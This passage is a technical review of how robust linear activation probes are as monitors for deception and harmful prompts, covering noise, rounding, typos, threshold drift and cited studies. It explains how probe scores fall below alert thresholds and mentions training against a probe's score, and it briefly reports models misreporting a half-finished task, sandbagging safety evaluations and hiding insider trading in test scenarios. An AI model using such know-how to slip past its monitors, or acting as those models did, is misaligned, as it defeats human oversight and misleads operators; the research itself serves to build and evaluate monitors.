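# How robust are probes for deception and harmful intent?

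## What a probe reads and what it means for one to be robust

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and estimates whether some property holds, such as whether the model is lying or a user wants help with a crime. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what each intermediate layer of a neural network contributes. Researchers later turned probes into safety monitors, a history that Kramár and colleagues (2026) trace in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Probes are attractive largely because they require much less computation than checking every message with a second language model, since they reuse activations the first model has already computed.

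A probe is robust to a change if its error rate stays about the same after the change, without anyone adjusting the probe. The change might be a typo in the prompt or a new version of the model. Whether a probe is robust to a particular change depends on what the probe reads.

### Activations, layers and tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream, and passes the sum to the next layer. Most probes read from the residual stream. It has 3,584 numbers per token in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B, two of the open models that Tsatsos (2026) examined in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base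 to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*.

A 200-token prompt in a 40-layer model yields 8,000 activations, so anyone building a probe has to choose which to use. The choice of layer affects accuracy a good deal. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Accuracy was close to chance (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network, and then declined slightly. Alain and Bengio had seen separation improve all the way to the last layer, but they attributed this to the requirement that the last layer separate the classes. A language model's last layer has to produce the next token, so there is no particular reason for a signal about deception to be strongest there.

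A probe's readout position, the token or tokens whose activations it reads, varies between studies. Tsatsos averages over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Boxo and colleagues use only the final token, because pooling over several lowered accuracy. For a benchmark of tool-using agents, *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores every token the agent writes and keeps the highest score.

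### Building a linear probe

Tsatsos's probe for harmful requests shows the procedure. He starts from 450 labelled prompts, 250 safe and 200 unsafe. He runs each through the model, records the activation h at one chosen layer, and rescales each coordinate so that none dominates merely because its values are large. A linear probe then gives each activation the score

s(h) = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

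where d is the width of the residual stream, w holds one weight per coordinate and b is a single offset. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into an estimated probability that the prompt is unsafe. Fitting means searching for the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible: the procedure, logistic regression, minimises the sum of −log p over the unsafe prompts and −log(1 − p) over the safe ones. It also penalises large weights. With several thousand weights and only 450 examples, an unpenalised fit could separate the training set by accident.

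Finally, the probe flags any activation whose score exceeds a threshold. The natural default is zero, where p is one half, but an operator can choose any threshold, usually by looking at the scores of harmless examples and deciding how many false alarms to tolerate.

Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it. The size of a disturbance is a poor guide to its effect on a probe, because a move at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged however large it is, while a small move along w may carry the activation across the threshold.

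Some probes skip the regression and set w to the difference between the two classes' mean activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) writes the score as w·φ(h) + b, where φ(h) = h gives the linear probe and other choices of φ give a curved boundary. Other probes apply the classifier to the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

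### Lies, intentions and harmful requests

Researchers build probes for at least three targets that are easy to confuse. One is false statements, which truth probes learn to detect from lists of true and false sentences about where cities are or what Spanish words mean. But a false statement isn't always a lie, because a model can be wrong. The usual definition of a lie, from the philosopher Don Fallis, requires that the speaker believe the statement is false. To apply this definition to models, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) treats an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when running as an ordinary assistant with no incentive to lie.

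Intent to deceive is a different target. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as "systematically attempting to cause a false belief in another entity" in order to bring about some outcome. By this definition an actor who speaks false lines on a stage deceives nobody. Conversely, a report can mislead by what it leaves out. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to add some songs to a playlist and remove others. It made the additions, abandoned the removals, marked the task complete and reported only the additions. A probe that checks sentences for falsehood could easily pass that report. (Zhang and colleagues label the misleading report, and make no claim about what the model intended.)

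Whether a request is harmful depends on what the user asks. It implies nothing about the model's honesty, since the model may refuse truthfully. Tsatsos's training set pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with the same question about a person, so that the word "kill" alone does not determine the label. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, want the score to rise when a user asks for help with an attack, fall below the alert threshold if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later starts to help. Their probe scores every token, and its training labels apply to separate chunks of the conversation. One label for a whole conversation would make it hard to tell whether a probe distinguishes the harmful request from the harmless reply.

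### Ranking cases and catching them

The most common measure of a probe's performance is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC). It equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score negative examples above positive ones.

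A working monitor needs a threshold, and AUC doesn't measure how well a probe does at any particular one. The detection rate at 1% false positives is the share of harmful cases that the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless ones. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful cases form two bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their means are d′ standard deviations apart. Then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold for 1% false positives is 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the detection rate is Φ(d′ − 2.33). An AUC of 0.96 then corresponds to a detection rate of only 56%, 0.99 to 83%, and 0.999 to 98%, so differences in the third decimal place of the AUC can matter.

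A change in conditions can widen the gap between the two measures. In the invented example below, a probe has scored 100 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, and its operator has set the threshold at 4.0. Then the score of every harmful request drops by 2.0.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 99 harmless requests | all 1.0 or lower | the same |
| Score of the remaining harmless request | 4.5 | 4.5 |
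| Scores of the 10 harmful requests | 4.2, 4.3, 4.6, 4.8, 5.0, 5.3, 5.5, 5.9, 6.2, 6.6 | 2.2, 2.3, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.3, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.6 |
| AUC | 0.998 | 0.991 |
| Harmless requests above 4.0 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Harmful requests above 4.0 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Of the 1,000 pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful request scores lower in 2 before the change and in 9 afterwards, so the AUC barely changes. Yet the probe now misses eight of the ten harmful requests. An operator who watched only the AUC would have no reason to look for these misses, but one who noticed them could lower the threshold to 2.0 and catch all ten again without adding false alarms.

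Published results also show that a probe can rank examples well and still miss many of the cases it should catch at a strict threshold. The probe for false claims in *AgentDecept* has an AUC of 0.979, but at a threshold calibrated to flag 1% of neutral turns, it catches only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs (18.9%). It catches 56.8% at the 2% threshold and all of them at 5%, so most of the deceptive runs score just below the strictest threshold. On one of the test suites in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 catches 64% of cases at a threshold certified for 5% false positives, below the 80% the study had set in advance as its requirement.

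A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless cases are counted. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines whether a threshold calibrated on one harmless population keeps its intended false-positive rate on another. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flag between 0% and 3% of ordinary instructions, but between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Detection rates can also change between collections. With a threshold that catches 90% of the unsafe prompts in his training collection, the probes catch only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in a different collection, because those prompts receive lower scores.

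### The reference result for deception

Much of the later work on deception probes starts from Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Their main model was Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The training data were simple true statements, each appearing once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. The researchers supplied the statement as the model's reply, so the reply is identical in both cases. Their probe was a logistic regression fitted to the activations at every token of the statement except the last five. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the last tokens are left out because a partial sentence such as "The blue whale is the…" is not yet true or false, so the probe cannot learn to read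 its truth value and has to learn whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

The tests were much less artificial than the training data. In one, the model plays characters with a motive to lie; in another, it hides insider trading from its manager at a simulated firm; and in a third, it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations. The probe's AUC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on unrelated chat, it flagged 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. This is impressive transfer for a classifier trained without any examples of lying, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence against deception.

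There are good reasons for that judgement. The AUC compares deceptive with honest responses in the same kind of scenario, but the 1% false positive rate was measured on everyday chat, where nothing prompts the model to lie. The rate could be different for honest answers given under pressure. The detection rate also varies somewhat between test sets or implementations. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe for *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* and obtained an AUC of 0.963 and a detection rate of 86.7% on the role-play test, using 1,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless cases. They considered this a match with the original.

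It is also unclear which target the probe has learned. Natarajan and colleagues argue that it is intent. They trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. That fits a probe that reads the effect of the instruction and largely ignores the content. But following an instruction to be dishonest is not quite the same as intending to deceive, and a test by von Klinski and colleagues shows the difference. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer factual questions both as a plain assistant and in roles such as a staunch flat-earther. Their copy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.862. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one without,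 so the prompt alone was enough to tell them apart. When they placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, the AUC fell to 0.438. Part of this drop reflects a change of target, since a model playing a flat-earther may not intend to deceive anybody, but the probe would still fail an operator who expected it to detect false answers.

The labels in the test sets can also be disputed. In the insider-trading scenario, the prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha with an elaborate persona, and Smith and colleagues question whether its lie to the manager is deception or obedient role-play. Bilal Chughtai co-wrote both their critique and the original paper.

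### What can change

Conditions can depart from those of the original fit in several ways:

- The activations may carry noise, small numerical disturbances that arise while the text stays the same.
- The surface of the text may differ, through typing errors or a rewording that preserves the meaning.
- The setting may be new: the same property turns up in a style, a persona or a kind of task that the training examples did not cover.
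- The model's weights may change, because its developer fine-tunes it, compresses it or replaces it with a successor. A probe that stays the same through all this is a frozen probe. If it has lost accuracy as a result, it is stale.
- The developer may train the model on the probe's own score, rewarding outputs that the probe rates as honest or harmless.

Training on the score pushes the activations along w, because it rewards the model for lowering w·h + b. Noise, typing errors and routine updates don't depend on the direction of w, so much of the movement they cause may be perpendicular to w and leave the score unchanged.

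### A lost signal and a misplaced readout

When a probe's detection rate collapses, the cause may be in the model or in the probe. Let δ be the vector from the mean activation of harmless cases to the mean activation of harmful ones. The gap between the average scores of the two groups is w·δ, which equals |w| |δ| cos θ, where θ is the angle between w and δ. If δ shrinks to almost nothing, or the scatter within each group becomes much larger than δ, no choice of w will separate the two groups at that layer. But δ may also keep its full length and rotate away from w, in which case the information is still there but the probe no longer reads it. At an angle of 30° a probe keeps 87% of the gap it would have if w pointed along δ, and at 90° it keeps none. A probe can also miss information that is still there because its threshold is wrong, as in the invented table, or because it reads the wrong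 token.

Training a new probe on activations recorded after the change can tell these cases apart. If the new probe works, the property is still linearly decodable and the old probe was reading the wrong direction. Natarajan and colleagues made a similar comparison across ten deception datasets. The default instruction-trained probe averaged an AUC of 0.689, while probes trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations evidently held much information that the default probe did not use.

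An AUC far below 0.5 can also be a sign that a probe is detecting something other than honesty. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeys it. Their copy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.170, whereas a probe with no signal would score about 0.5. It was detecting something that usually accompanies honesty, most likely compliance with instructions, and the test reversed that association. They also trained their own probe on data that included questions where the instruction demanded the wrong answer. That probe scored 1.000 on the same test and 0.976 on the persona test, where the older probe had scored 0.438.

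Such different probes can work on the same model because a property like deception occupies more than one direction. Boxo and colleagues trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 usable directions in a model of 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in two larger ones. Some of these may track features that only accompany deception in the dataset. Still, many choices of w will do well on the training examples, and the fitting procedure does not favour one that will keep working after a change.

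The right repair depends on why the probe failed. If the threshold has drifted, the operator needs only a fresh sample of harmless cases. If the direction has changed, the operator needs new labelled examples of both kinds and has to refit the probe. If the signal has gone from a layer, the operator has to look at another layer or use another kind of monitor. But a refit can mislead the operator about whether the signal is still there. A refitted probe may succeed by finding a new shortcut, such as a telltale word in the new examples, which is one reason to treat Natarajan and colleagues' 0.993 as an upper bound. A linear probe's failure means only that no linear boundary works at that layer and readout position. Tsatsos notes of his own probes that the information may be there in non-linear form, or spread over several layers.

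## Noise in the activations and why its direction matters

The same text does not always produce exactly the same activations. Computers store them to a limited number of digits, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware and on the order in which it adds numbers up. Researchers also add noise deliberately, to find out how much a model or a probe can tolerate. Either way, the probe reads h + δ in place of h, where δ is the shift. (The previous section used δ for the vector between the mean activations of two classes. Here that vector is g.)

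### How far a shift moves the score

A linear probe's score is w·h + b, so the shifted activation scores

s(h + δ) = w·h + w·δ + b = s(h) + w·δ

and the change is w·δ. For a shift of length ε, the change is largest when δ points along w, where it equals ε|w|.

A shift of length ε in a random direction typically moves the score by about ε|w|/√d, upwards as often as downwards. This follows from symmetry. If we choose d perpendicular axes, with the first along w, the squares of the shift's components along them add up to ε². All directions are equally likely, so each square averages ε²/d, and the typical component along w is ε/√d. The change in the score is |w| times that component.

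The open model Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, whose square root is 64, so a shift along w changes the score 64 times as much as a typical random shift of the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that |w| = 1, that an activation has length 100, and that its score is 2 above the threshold. A shift of length 2 directly against w brings the score down to the threshold. A random shift of length 2 typically changes the score by 0.03. To change the score by 2, a random shift would typically need a length of about 128, which is longer than the activation.

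Many studies report a disturbance as an angle. If an activation of length R turns through an angle θ and keeps its length, its tip moves a straight-line distance of 2R sin(θ/2). This is because the old position, the new position and the origin form an isosceles triangle, which splits into two right-angled triangles, each with a short side of R sin(θ/2). With R = 100, the shift of length 2 that is enough to cross the margin is a rotation of only 1.1°. A rotation of 10° moves the activation by 17.4, which changes the score by almost nine times the margin if the movement is along w, but by only about 0.27 if the direction is random. An angle alone, such as the rotation that a typing error causes, is therefore a poor predictor of a probe's errors.

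Rotating an activation by a large angle θ does some damage even in a random direction, because it multiplies the activation's component along its original direction by cos θ. This shrinks w·h by 1.5% at 10° and by half at 60°.

The factor of 64 also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and noise that arises inside a model passes through the same weights, so it probably also tends to be stronger along those directions. A probe whose w lies along one of them would then be more affected by noise than the formula suggests.

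### Noise size against probe accuracy

The error rates an operator cares about depend on how much noise spreads the probe's scores across many cases. Experiments usually add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the activation's d coordinates. The noise vector then has a length of about σ√d, but if the probe's weight vector w has length 1, the noise in the score has a standard deviation of σ, regardless of d.

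Suppose a probe's mean scores for harmless and harmful cases are 4 apart, and each group has a standard deviation of 1. The AUC is 0.998, and the probe detects 95% of harmful cases at a 1% false positive rate. Now add noise with σ = 1 to each of the 4,096 activation dimensions. Each noise vector is about 64 long, 16 times the distance between the two means, yet the AUC only falls to 0.977. The error rates change more. At the original threshold, false positives rise from 1% to 5% and detection falls to 88%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% false positive rate reduces detection to 69%.

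The important quantity here is the ratio of |g|, the distance between the class means, to σ. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) calls this the directional signal-to-noise ratio and measures how well it predicts a probe's accuracy. Zolfaghari trained two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers to questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, and used a linear probe to classify which copy an activation came from. Without noise, the probe at the best layer had an AUC of 1.000 in four of the models and 0.9997 in the fifth.

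A first sweep added noise only to the activations of the copy trained on wrong answers, raising σ from 0 to 2.0. At σ = 2.0, the AUC in the early layers fell to 0.610 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.666 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.762 in Qwen2.5-7B. In the late layers it stayed at 0.98 or above in every model, and the Gemma-2 models hardly changed at any depth. Because the other copy's activations stayed clean, this sweep could not test whether noise pushes honest cases over a threshold. Zolfaghari recognised the asymmetry and repeated the test with noise on both classes. The AUC then fell to between 0.498 and 0.859, apparently at each model's weakest layer. Layers with a signal-to-noise ratio above about 16 at σ = 0.1 kept an AUC above 0.96, while those with a ratio below 4 generally fell under 0.80.

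A probe on the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B separates the two copies perfectly, but their mean activations are only 0.05 apart, while a typical activation has a length of about 31. At σ = 0.1, the ratio of that distance to σ is 0.51. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, no linear probe at that ratio can have an AUC above about 0.64. A probe can therefore score perfectly on clean data and still tolerate almost no noise, and someone who chose a layer by clean AUC alone might well have picked this one.

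For a fixed σ, the size of the noise relative to the activation also varies by layer. In that layer, noise with σ = 2.0 has a length of about 128, four times that of the activation. Von Strauss found in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) that activations in the same family of models grow longer with depth, so the same σ is a relatively smaller disturbance in a late layer. This may explain part of the late layers' apparent robustness.

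Zolfaghari's probes also haven't been shown to work as deception monitors, because they distinguish two differently trained copies of a model, and neither copy need intend to deceive. The probes may partly be detecting the training itself. When Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 or higher. Nobody appears to have published a comparable noise sweep for a probe that detects strategic deception or harmful requests. Those probes' tolerance to random noise is inferred from the geometry, and it depends on the distance between class means, which few studies report.

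A related experiment added noise to the model's weights. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model will succeed on benchmark questions. Gaussian noise of 20% of each parameter's typical size cut the model's actual score from 0.498 to 0.292. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.789 to 0.760, so it still ranked the questions almost as well as before. But it predicted a score of 0.456 for the damaged model, missing most of the decline. A deception probe with the same fault would keep a fairly high AUC, but its threshold would no longer suit the changed model.

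### Rounding stored activations

An operator who logs activations for later checks may want to save space by rounding each coordinate to 8 or 4 bits. This doesn't alter the model's computation, whereas storing its weights in fewer bits does. Von Strauss tested rounding on the last-token activations of several Llama and Qwen models. At each layer, the rounding used evenly spaced values between −M and M, where M was the largest coordinate in any of the prompts. With b bits, neighbouring values are 2M/(2^b − 1) apart.

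Rounding moves each coordinate by at most half a step, so it moves an activation with d coordinates by at most √d/2 steps, or 32 steps when d = 4,096. The score of a probe with weight vector w could change by 32|w| steps only if all the weights had the same size and every rounding error was as large as possible and pushed the score in the same direction. If the errors are independent and evenly distributed, the score typically changes by 0.29|w| steps, less than a hundredth of that limit.

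At 8 bits, independence is a fair assumption. Suppose M is 20 and the activation has length 100 as before. The step is then 0.16, and the typical change in the score is about 0.05, against a margin of 2. At 4 bits, the step is 2.7 and the typical coordinate has a size of 1.6. Most coordinates are closer to zero than to the next permitted value, so rounding sets them to zero. The error in each of these coordinates is exactly minus the coordinate, so it is no longer random noise. If the signal for deception consists of small contributions from many coordinates, rounding could delete much of it. A few unusually large coordinates make the problem worse because they stretch the scale for all the others. Von Strauss notes that a separate scale for each coordinate, or one that ignores extreme values, could reduce the distortion.

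Von Strauss counted how often rounding made two different prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts indistinguishable, but didn't test a probe. At 8 bits, no two prompts had the same activation in any of the models. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs did in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. This agrees with von Strauss's proof that rounding cannot give two prompts the same activation as long as the rounding step is smaller than the distance between the closest pair divided by √d.

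The collision counts set only a loose limit on a probe's accuracy. Two prompts with the same rounded activation must receive the same score, so if one is harmful and the other harmless, the probe misclassifies one of them. But a probe can also fail when rounding is far too fine to give any two prompts the same activation, if it pushes their scores across the threshold. Finding no collisions at 8 bits is encouraging, but an operator would still need to compare scores before and after rounding.

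### What later layers do to noise

The calculations so far apply to noise in the layer that the probe reads. Further computation can weaken or amplify noise from an earlier layer before it reaches the probe.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activation after the first layer at the last token of one prompt and moved it in small steps towards the corresponding activation of another prompt, running the rest of the model at each step. For unrelated prompts, the output stayed nearly constant at first, changed abruptly partway through, then stayed nearly constant again. The residual stream seemed to contain stable regions, in which small shifts had little effect, separated by sharp boundaries. Models with random weights showed no such pattern. The boundaries became sharper over the course of training and in larger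 models, up to the 7 billion parameters they tested. Similar patterns appeared in several other model families, though not in Gemma.

These flat regions are also called activation plateaus. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that plateaus in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, were wider around activations the model had produced itself than around random points with the same mean and covariance. The direction of a shift also mattered. The output changed most steeply after an activation had moved about 21 on average towards another real activation, compared with 26 towards a random point.

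Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the effect of direction more precisely. They take an activation a from an early layer and turn it towards a chosen direction v without changing its length:

a(α) = cos α · a + sin α · |a| · v⊥/|v⊥|

Here v⊥ is the part of v perpendicular to a. They then run the rest of the model and measure how far the residual stream has moved at the second-to-last layer. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this movement exceeds a set threshold.

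Their main comparison is between single concepts and mixtures of two. To get a direction for gender, for example, they subtract the mean activation for sentences like "She ran home" from the mean for matched sentences like "He ran home". This contrastive recipe is also how some probes obtain w. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two concepts. A mixture with shares cos φ and sin φ breaks the plateau at an angle α, which they describe with the equation

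(sin α cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

and they fit the exponent p to the measured angles. If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as a single concept, once the formula has allowed for the sensitivity of each. If p is greater than 2, the model responds less to a push that is divided between two concepts than to one that is concentrated on a single concept.

In Gemma-2-9B, the median p was 2.30 for contrastive directions and 2.02 for random ones. It was also 2.02 for a stricter control, which used differences between randomly paired activations. These differences have the natural shape of activations but no common concept. The contrastive result held in all six models tested. As the concept directions were gradually turned towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.

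The difference between p = 2.3 and p = 2 has little practical effect. For an equal mixture of two equally sensitive concepts, the equation gives sin α = 2^(1/2 − 1/p) sin α₁. At p = 2.3 the factor is 1.046, so the mixture needs a push only about 5% larger. Individual directions differed much more. By one measure of the model's response, the most sensitive direction was about 70 times as sensitive as the least.

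Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret the result as a sign of error correction. According to a common theory, a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another, and later layers have to suppress this interference while preserving the concepts. They also consider that the plateaus might instead reflect a general robustness that the model learned in training, or a tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the region where normal ones lie.

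Any of these explanations would have a similar consequence for a probe that reads a concept direction. If noise enters at an early layer and the probe reads a later one, the layers in between should remove random noise slightly more effectively than a shift along the concept direction, which moves the probe's score most. Random noise would then change the score less than the 1/√d formula implies. This is an inference, because the experiment measured how far the whole residual stream moved and did not use a probe. It also measured that movement near the end of the network, and plateaus are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement. A probe in the middle of the network would therefore benefit less, and noise in the probe's own layer reaches it uncorrected.

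Deception may also differ from the concepts in these experiments, which included natural languages, programming languages and gender. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), a study of Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, concludes that deception is spread over many weak features and has no simple linear direction. If so, the model could process a shift along a deception probe's w more like a mixture than a single concept, and the later layers might suppress the shift somewhat better.

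Shifts along a concept direction also fade. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) added concept vectors to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared each run with an unmodified one. Over the following layers, the component of the difference along the added vector shrank roughly exponentially, and the angle between the two residual streams narrowed. The narrowing angle is weaker evidence of fading than it seems, because activations in this model grow longer with depth, so even a shift of constant length would produce a shrinking angle.

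The shrinking component is better evidence, but some of the disturbance may have moved into other directions. In a related test, Hahami and colleagues disturbed one of five sentences at layer 2 and checked which sentence each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had shifted its attention towards. In layers 20 to 31, this was still the disturbed sentence 37% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. If a disturbance moves into other directions, a probe that measures the original direction would detect little of it, though a probe on another direction might detect more.

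### When noise changes the answer

Noise can also change what the model does. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend an honest or a deceptive option in dilemmas where honesty has a downside, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a colleague's work when correcting the mistake would mean losing a raise. The researchers added Gaussian noise at one intermediate layer for every token the model generated, at 2% of the length of the last token's activation. When the model reasoned before answering, noise reversed deceptive recommendations significantly more often than honest ones.

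This measures the model's behaviour and does not involve a probe. With the invented figures above, one random shift of 2% would change a probe's score by about 0.03. Noise also seems to have little effect on the model unless it is repeated. When the researchers had the model answer immediately and added noise only once, they mostly found no effect.

Yuan and colleagues propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of the model's activations than honest ones, so noise moves the model out of them more easily. A simpler explanation could account for part of the result. The models favoured honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately. If noise merely makes the model answer again, most new answers will be honest, so deceptive answers will flip more often regardless of the regions' size or stability. Yuan and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they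 had the model regenerate its reasoning without noise.

They also tested the geometry more directly. They took pairs of reasoning traces that ended in the same answer and moved step by step from one trace's final activation to the other's. They then counted the paths along which the probability of that answer never fell below one half. They did this with and without noise scaled to the activations' length.

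| Model | Honest pairs, no noise | Deceptive pairs, no noise | Honest pairs, noise | Deceptive pairs, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 83.9% | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 49.7% | 87.4% | 38.4% |

In Gemma 3 12B and Olmo 3 7B, deceptive answers seem to occupy more broken-up regions than honest answers do, but this gap exists even without noise, and noise hardly widens it. In the two smaller models, a gap appears only with noise, and it is slight. The evidence that deceptive states are fragile is therefore uneven across models.

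Even so, these reversals complicate any test of a deception probe under noise. If the noise leads the model to recommend honesty, a lower probe score may be correct, but a researcher who kept the original label would count it as a miss. Researchers therefore have to relabel each noisy answer or add the noise only to the copy of the activation that the probe reads.

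## Typing errors and the position a probe reads

A typing error changes the text, so the model's activations differ from the altered token onwards. The model often still answers correctly. When a user asks for the capital of "Crance", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct replies that the user probably meant France, and answers Paris. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested whether a probe for malicious prompts is equally robust to typing errors. All three work at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and deploys such probes, so they have a commercial interest in finding that any weakness can be repaired.

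### How far the effect of a typo reaches

They first measured activations without a probe. In 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words, they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard and compared the activations with and without the typo at four layers in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. At the misspelt token, the typo rotated the activation by 43° to 56° on average, depending on the model and layer, but hardly changed its length. In Llama, the effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens at all four layers, and it faded in much the same way at the deepest layers of the other two models.

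Zenity Labs' blog post *Your Model Reads Through Typos. Your Probe Doesn't* compares the initial rotation with the angle between two unrelated prompts, which averages 34.6°, and concludes that a typo moves a prompt's representation further than a change of subject does. This comparison is misleading because an activation partly encodes which token it belongs to. The 34.6° was measured at the end-of-turn token, a special token that closes every user message and is the same in both prompts, while the typo figure compares activations at two different tokens.

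The effect probably fades because each later token has its own identity and draws on the misspelt one only as part of a wider context. The model also seems to correct for the typo. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions and asked for the matching word, using only definitions that each model had answered correctly without typos. With one typo, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 still found the word 86% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter version 95%. Some neurons responded especially strongly to typos, and those in the middle layers appeared to use the wider context to recover the meaning. Switching off the most responsive 0.5% of neurons reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 86% to 73% on misspelt definitions and from 100% to 84% on clean ones, so these neurons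 evidently do more than correct for typos.

Many probes for harmful prompts read only the end-of-turn token, or another token close to it. How far that activation moves depends on the edit and on how close it is, as David and colleagues measured in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Edit | Distance from the end-of-turn token | Rotation at the end-of-turn token |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring key | 10 tokens | 4.7° |
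| Missing space | 10 tokens | 3.4° |
| Question mark replaced by full stop | 1 token | 7.9° |
| Question mark replaced by slash | 1 token | 26.4° |

The paper's discussion section at one point gives 43° to 56° as the rotation of the end-of-turn activation. The measurements contradict this and show that those figures are for the misspelt token itself. In short messages, however, the end-of-turn activation can rotate almost as much. It rotated by 31° to 46° in four worked examples with typos in the last word or in every second word.

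Unlike random noise, typos seem to move activations in a partly systematic direction. The evidence comes from Korean, whose letters combine into syllable blocks, so a typo can change a letter inside a block. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish misspelt questions from clean ones using the last token's activation. They trained it on three kinds of typo and tested it on a fourth, with different questions. Its average AUC was between 0.905 and 0.943 in four models, so different kinds of typo must shift the activation in a partly shared direction. Nobody seems to have measured how closely that direction aligns with the weight vector w of a safety probe.

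### What typos do to detection

For the probe test, David and colleagues assembled 168,440 prompts from 29 public datasets. About a third were malicious: harmful requests, scams, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and prompt injections (instructions planted to divert a model from its task). They trained a linear probe that read the end-of-turn token in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using prompts without added typing errors. With five-fold cross-validation, they trained on four fifths of the data and tested on the remaining fifth, rotating until every prompt had been in a test set.

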